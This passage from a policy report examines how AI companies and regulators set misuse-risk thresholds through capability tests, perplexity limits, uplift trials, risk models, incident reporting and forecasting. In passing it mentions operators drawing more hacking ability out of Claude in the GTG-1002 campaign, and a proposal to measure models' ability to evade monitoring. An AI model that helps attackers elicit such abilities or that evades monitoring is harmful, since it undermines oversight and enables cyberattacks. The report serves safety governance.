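| Failure to show that risk is low | Possible, but Anthropic's policy required no such argument for hacking | Early, in May 2025 | Companies judge their own arguments |

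### Test scores with a safety margin

Test scores are the easiest trigger to apply. *Frontier Capability Assessments*, by the industry body Frontier Model Forum, describes how companies can combine three kinds of test. They first compare a new model with one they already consider safe. If the new model is stronger, they test whether it removes a specific bottleneck, such as a novice's lack of laboratory skill. If no bottleneck clearly remains, they simulate a large part of an attack with and without the model. This order reserves the slow and expensive tests for the few models that need them.

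A safety margin places the alarm below the dangerous level, so that the company has time to respond. Its size should depend on how fast models improve between tests. Suppose a company considers a model dangerous if it can complete hacking tasks that take an expert 40 hours. If that length doubles every four months and the company tests every six months, the length grows between tests by:

2^(6/4) = 2.8

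The company would have to raise the alarm at about 14 hours, and earlier still if its safeguards take months to build.

This margin allows for better models but not for better use of the same model. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) describes a test in which GPT-4 Turbo exploited only 5% of software flaws of a common type. When other researchers gave the same model better tools and instructions, it exploited 71% at the first attempt and all of them after several attempts. GTG-1002's operators did something similar with Claude.

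Barnett and Thiergart, who worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, conclude that a test can establish only a lower bound on a model's abilities. They also question the assumption behind every safety margin, that a weaker warning sign will appear well before the dangerous ability. The two could appear together if one improvement produces both. They still think tests can assess misuse of current models in principle, provided the testers are better than attackers at drawing out a model's abilities. That is easier when the attackers are amateurs than when they are states.

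### OpenAI's proposed limit on text prediction

OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, by Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, called on 30 November 2026 for limits on how capable AI becomes relative to people. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) explains that companies would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each limit, and that the limits could loosen as safety methods improve. OpenAI suggests tracking progress with a different measure, perplexity, which it calls its "closest approximation of model IQ".

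Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text it has not seen. The text is divided into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and the model gives a probability to each possible next token. If pᵢ is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, then over N tokens:

loss = −(1/N) × Σ ln pᵢ

perplexity = e^loss

A model that always gives the correct token a 25% chance has a perplexity of 4, and one that gives it a 50% chance has a perplexity of 2. Lower perplexity is better. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had made the case for the measure eight days earlier in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026). He argues that the many techniques of modern AI mostly make use of an intelligence that comes from learning to predict a very large body of text.

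Pretraining loss can still track progress when models get every question right on other tests, and it can show when the pace changes. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, examined OpenAI's figures for METR. The loss of OpenAI's models on a fixed sample of the company's own code fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast, though the recent period is short. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the curve's shape may be an artefact of measurement, but Mowshowitz doubts it.

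Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He welcomes shared measurements and publishes Anthropic's own loss curve, but argues that loss is a poor basis for a limit. Loss measures a model after pretraining, the first stage of training, so it misses what the model later learns through reinforcement learning. A company could also make its loss look worse without weakening the model. A limit on pretraining alone would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers harder to keep safe.

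OpenAI's models illustrate the first objection. The table uses figures from Faisal (2026), *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*. The scores come from Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many test results into one number.

| Model | Loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.90 | 149 |
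| GPT-4.5 | About 0.88 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable model. This would have had serious consequences for misuse, because o3 matched a top team of virologists. o3's loss was almost the same as GPT-4o's, so no limit on loss could have separated the two. Epoch AI found that the best score on its index began to rise almost twice as fast in April 2024, roughly when companies turned to reasoning models and reinforcement learning.

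Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, had already warned that laws built around pretraining could miss progress made in other ways. But Kaplan's objection is strongest against a limit based on loss alone, and Pachocki had proposed using loss with other measurements. Kaplan would add a model's overall ability after training, its ability to evade monitoring and how much AI is speeding up AI research. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, likewise thinks monitoring and AI's share of AI research deserve as much attention as model performance.

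The two companies are mainly concerned with keeping control of AI systems that improve themselves, so even a good limit of this kind would not replace thresholds for misuse. OpenAI has not said where the first limit should be or who would enforce it. Perplexity could still be useful as an early signal. The Frontier Model Forum notes that developers can measure it on scientific or technical text during training, before ordinary tests work. An unexpected fall in perplexity on virology papers, for example, could lead a company to start its biology tests sooner.

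### Measured uplift

Uplift is closer to real harm because it concerns what people can do with a model. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend testing people alone, the model alone and the two together. Their main measure is a ratio:

U = performance with AI / performance without AI

A ratio of 1 means the model makes no difference. Under one proposed standard, a study should have at least a 95% chance of detecting the smallest effect that would be a safety concern, such as a fivefold improvement. By that standard, the 153-person trial was reassuring, because its confidence interval for the core tasks ended well below a fivefold gain.

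But a fivefold gain may be too high a threshold for a weapon that could cause an epidemic. To have a 95% chance of detecting a smaller gain, such as a doubling of the trial's 6.6% success rate, researchers would need more than 500 people in each group. Few companies could run a trial of that size before every release.

The ratio can also mislead when few people succeed. An improvement from 1% to 5% has the same ratio as one from 10% to 50%, but the second creates ten times as many newly capable people. If nobody succeeds without AI, the ratio is infinite, and Vaccaro and colleagues treat this as a sign of a new capability that deserves the closest scrutiny. But a group of 76 people with a true success rate of 2% has a 22% chance of containing no successes (0.98⁷⁶). A single chance success in the group with AI would then make the ratio infinite. A threshold should therefore use the difference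 in success rates as well as the ratio.

Because trials are slow, Vaccaro and colleagues propose estimating a new model's uplift from its test scores, using a statistical relationship fitted to earlier trials. They would run new trials only as spot checks and for models with worrying estimates. This would suit companies that release models every few months, but there are too few trials to fit the relationship well. The estimates could also be badly wrong when the relationship is applied to a different kind of task, since the large gains on written biology problems did not clearly carry over to the laboratory.

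Measured uplift is thus better suited to expensive decisions that can wait. A trial could show whether a company should keep, tighten or remove safeguards it added on weaker evidence.

### Estimated risk

A risk threshold directly limits expected harm, for example by requiring that a model not raise the yearly damage from ransomware by more than a set amount. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) argues that risk thresholds are more principled than capability thresholds but harder to apply reliably. It recommends that companies use risk thresholds to decide where to set capability thresholds, then rely mainly on the capability thresholds for decisions about models.

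The most detailed attempt to calculate such risks for hacking comes from SaferAI, a research organisation. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, modelled nine kinds of attack. Each model multiplies four quantities:

yearly damage = number of attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

The researchers first used past cases and threat reports to estimate each quantity for attackers without AI. Experts then estimated how it would change if attackers had an AI model with a given score on two hacking tests. A computer drew thousands of random values from the experts' ranges to calculate the total risk. In seven of the nine risk models, the best AI systems of the time increased the risk, and no single factor dominated.

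This approach can catch a danger that separate thresholds miss. If AI raises each of the four quantities by 50%, no single change looks dramatic, but the damage grows about fivefold (1.5⁴ ≈ 5.1). That pattern is plausible because attackers use AI at every stage of an attack.

Errors in the estimates also multiply. If each estimate is wrong by a factor of two in the same direction, the total is wrong by a factor of 16. Nine human experts made estimates for only one kind of attack, and language models playing the role of experts supplied the rest. The humans disagreed most about the number of attackers, their attempts and the damage. Their disagreement grew as the test tasks got harder, and the harder tasks matter most for a threshold on future models. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions.

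The models are more useful for finding out why people disagree. One expert may think AI will bring in many new attackers, while another expects existing attackers to succeed more often. Police and company records could help settle that question, but there is nothing to check in a dispute over whether a model is "high risk".

### A required argument that risk stays low

Another design requires the company to show that its model is safe enough, as Anthropic's policy did when it released Claude Opus 4 under stronger safeguards. This protects against weak tests, because an unclear result triggers the safeguards. But showing that a model is safe enough gets harder as models improve. Zhang quotes Anthropic's warning from February 2026 that clearly ruling out the next threshold "may soon be difficult or impossible". If no company can do it, every new model triggers the safeguards and the threshold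 no longer distinguishes between models.

MIRI researchers think that the companies' arguments were never good enough. Collman, Rogero and Brewer, in *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, reviewed five frameworks, including Anthropic's from March 2025 and OpenAI's from December 2023. They accuse the companies of treating what a test found as everything a model can do, and of guarding against a list of foreseeable dangers without estimating the risk from dangers they had missed. None of the frameworks required probabilities. Collman and colleagues want companies to publish:

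- the total risk they expect to cause;
- how reliable their safeguards are;
- how often their tests give false alarms and how often they miss a real danger;
- how much remaining risk they accept;
- how they reached each number.

The miss rate alone can change a decision. Suppose a company thinks there is a 10% chance that its model has passed a threshold. Its test flags 80% of models that have passed and 20% of those that have not. If the test raises no alarm, the chance falls to:

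(0.10 × 0.20) / (0.10 × 0.20 + 0.90 × 0.80) = 2.7%

Under the 5% rule, the company can release the model without extra safeguards. But if the test misses half of the models that have passed the threshold, the same result leaves a 6.5% chance that this model has passed it, and the company should add the safeguards. A company that doesn't know its test's miss rate can't tell which case applies.

The charge of overconfidence fits the frameworks better than it fits some of the companies' later statements, since Anthropic has openly described its uncertainty. Collman and colleagues' request for numbers doesn't depend on their belief that superintelligence would most likely end in disaster, which the record on misuse can't confirm or refute. The numbers would often be poor, as in the 2015 survey where experts put the chance of a biological attack anywhere from 1% to 100%. But outsiders can score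 a poor estimate and see whether the next one is better, which they can't do with a statement that a risk is "acceptable".

### Who is the attacker?

A threshold also needs to say whom the model helps. Zhang proposes describing attackers by six attributes, which testers would fix before they begin, much as medical researchers register a trial:

- technical sophistication;
- prior knowledge of the field;
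- organisational capacity;
- operational infrastructure, such as a laboratory or a set of servers;
- money;
- time.

These attributes explain more of the record than a single scale from novice to state does. Aum Shinrikyo had money and time but little practical knowledge of bacteria, while Bruce Ivins, whom the FBI blamed for the anthrax letters, had expertise and a laboratory but no organisation. An AI model that gives good advice about bacteria might have helped the cult a great deal but Ivins very little.

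The same list shows which conclusions a study can support. We can infer little from the laboratory trial about what a trained biologist could do with a year to spend, or what a novice could do if they had to build a laboratory in secret.

Companies would have to choose a few profiles, because six attributes with three levels each give 729 combinations. They would also need to add motive and caution, which Zhang's attributes leave out. AI can change an actor's profile, as it did for the lone activist whose AI agents took the place of a team.

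### Observed misuse and incident reports

A trigger based on real attacks avoids the question of whether a test resembles real conditions. An American software security directive already bases repair deadlines partly on whether attackers are known to have exploited a flaw. An AI company could similarly promise to tighten its safeguards within a month of confirming a new method of misuse. Such a rule would have helped after GTG-1002, when criminals and activists took up similar methods.

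A threshold policy can't rely only on observed attacks, because someone has to suffer the first one and someone else has to notice it. Waiting for attacks also works badly for downloadable models, which their makers can't withdraw. It works better for fraud, because individual losses are limited and victims have a reason to come forward, although many don't know whether AI was involved.

New laws could improve the evidence. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. From January 2027, New York's RAISE Act will require reports within 72 hours. For the EU, the law firm BCLP lists deadlines of two days if a model has led to serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and five days after a serious cybersecurity breach.

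Reporting attacks promptly would date them more accurately and make the record depend less on which cases companies choose to publish. Anthropic took about two months to disclose GTG-1002. But SB 53 covers misuse mainly when it causes catastrophic harm, which the law defines as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. GTG-1002 and the $25.6 million deepfake theft in Hong Kong both appear to fall far below that threshold. California's yearly summaries could therefore show no catastrophic misuse even as smaller attacks become more common.

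A lower reporting threshold would be more useful for forecasting. Regulators could ask for a confidential report of every confirmed break-in in which an AI agent carried out most of the attack, including the model used and the date the attack began. After a few years, they would have a base rate to compare with the models' earlier test scores.

### Forecasts that regulators can score

The EU is the first of these authorities to ask companies for dated forecasts. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out how developers can meet their safety duties under the EU's AI Act. The code is voluntary, as CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains. It asks companies to sort risks into tiers and to estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of their models has reached. They may give a range of dates or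 a set of probabilities.

Digital Watch's *EU advances GPAI framework with focus on forecasting systemic risks* reports that the European Commission is considering combining these estimates across the industry. That could produce a useful record fairly quickly. If ten companies gave probabilities for four kinds of risk twice a year, regulators would have 80 forecasts a year to score, although many would tend to be right or wrong at the same time because the companies' models improve at similar rates.

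The forecasts will be hard to score unless companies define each tier in advance and let someone else decide when a model has reached it. Even then, an accurate forecast would predict only what a model can do. To learn whether the tiers are related to harm, regulators would need a second forecast from each company, of the probability of a confirmed attack of a stated size within, say, two years of a model reaching the tier.
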